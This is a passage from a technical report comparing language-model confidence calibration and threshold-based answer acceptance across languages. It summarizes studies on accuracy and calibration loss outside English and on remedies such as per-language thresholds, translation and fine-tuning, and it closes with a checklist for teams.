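| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer answers (80% compared with 85%). The average AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.87, so confidence still distinguished correct answers from wrong ones almost as well. Losses were much larger on some tasks. On safety questions in Swahili, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 11.6 points.

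A confidence threshold set for English can also hold back correct answers in other languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, with a threshold of 0.9 for handling a request automatically. OpenAI's model handled 59% of the English requests automatically, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Lower accuracy doesn't fully explain this gap, because even among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and the other language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model. ECE did not reveal any difference between English and the other languages for OpenAI's model.

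Translation from English doesn't fully explain the English advantage. When native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and these were then translated into English, the English versions still passed more often, by 25 to 33 points.

The two studies' results are compatible, though Yao and colleagues stress that the accepted answers were rarely wrong and Du and colleagues stress the extra errors. In Yao and colleagues' test, the error rate among accepted answers also rose, from 3.6% in English to as much as 7.0% in other languages for Microsoft's model and 8.2% for Perplexity's. Confidence drops enough outside English that many correct answers are held back, but not enough to keep the error rate from rising.

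### What helped

Setting a separate threshold for each language restored most of the lost accuracy in Du and colleagues' test. With 50 graded answers per language, 93.7% of the accepted answers were correct, and this rose to 94.7% with 200. But the models accepted only 73% of answers on average, and 60% in Tamil. Temperature scaling with 500 answers per language lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.029. A temperature fitted in English overcorrected and left the models underconfident.

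These averages hide failures in individual languages. Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds on 500 graded requests per language, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. The average error rate on new requests was close to 5%, but about half of the thresholds gave a higher rate, since a threshold fitted exactly to a limit will often exceed it on new data. They also tried a statistical test that approves a threshold only with 90% confidence that its true error rate is within the limit. With 300 graded requests per language, the test approved a threshold in 63% of attempts for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

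Translating each request into English before passing it to the model reduced the gap from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. With translation, OpenAI's model handled 58% of the Swahili requests, though its error rate on them rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. When thresholds were set to give every language the same error rate, the share of requests handled was still 7–14 points higher in English, down from 17–19 points.

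Du and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 24,000 questions each, using the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option as the score. With the two Qwen models, training in English alone reduced the extra overconfidence in other languages from 2.5 points to about 1, so calibration learned in English did carry over. Adding other languages brought no clear further gain. The accuracy loss was harder to reduce. Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil before training, 19.6 after training in English, and 13.9 when 2,000 of the training questions were in Tamil. Google's Gemma 4 lost only 3.9 points without any fine-tuning, so choosing a different base model helped far more than fine-tuning.

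### Languages with little training data

The evidence is weakest for the languages where errors are most common. Thoresen and Smart (2026) found in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that models invented facts more often in languages with less training data, particularly Icelandic. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of more than 100 languages, Llama 3 had an average ECE of 0.05 in English and 0.23 in the others. Activations from somewhat earlier layers gave better-calibrated confidence than the final layer, so part of the problem may be how the model turns its internal signal into output.

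Recalibration won't always be enough. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial decision model called Jev on regional languages of Indonesia. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was no higher than in Indonesian, but its confidence scores were worse at separating correct answers from errors. Human translation into Indonesian raised accuracy by up to 37.2 points.

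Before using an English threshold in another language, a team should take these steps:

1. Collect a few hundred questions that native speakers wrote or translated, with English versions, and have a native speaker check a sample of the grades.
2. Compare accuracy and AUROC in the two languages.
3. Apply the English threshold and count the wrong answers it accepts and the correct answers it holds back. Repeat the second count using only questions that the model gets right in both languages.
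4. Count refusals on known and unknown questions separately, with the prompt in the user's language.

If the AUROC is close to the English one, a new threshold should be enough, and the team should set it a little stricter than the threshold estimated from the sample. If the AUROC is much lower, it is better to translate the questions or switch to a base model that is stronger in that language.
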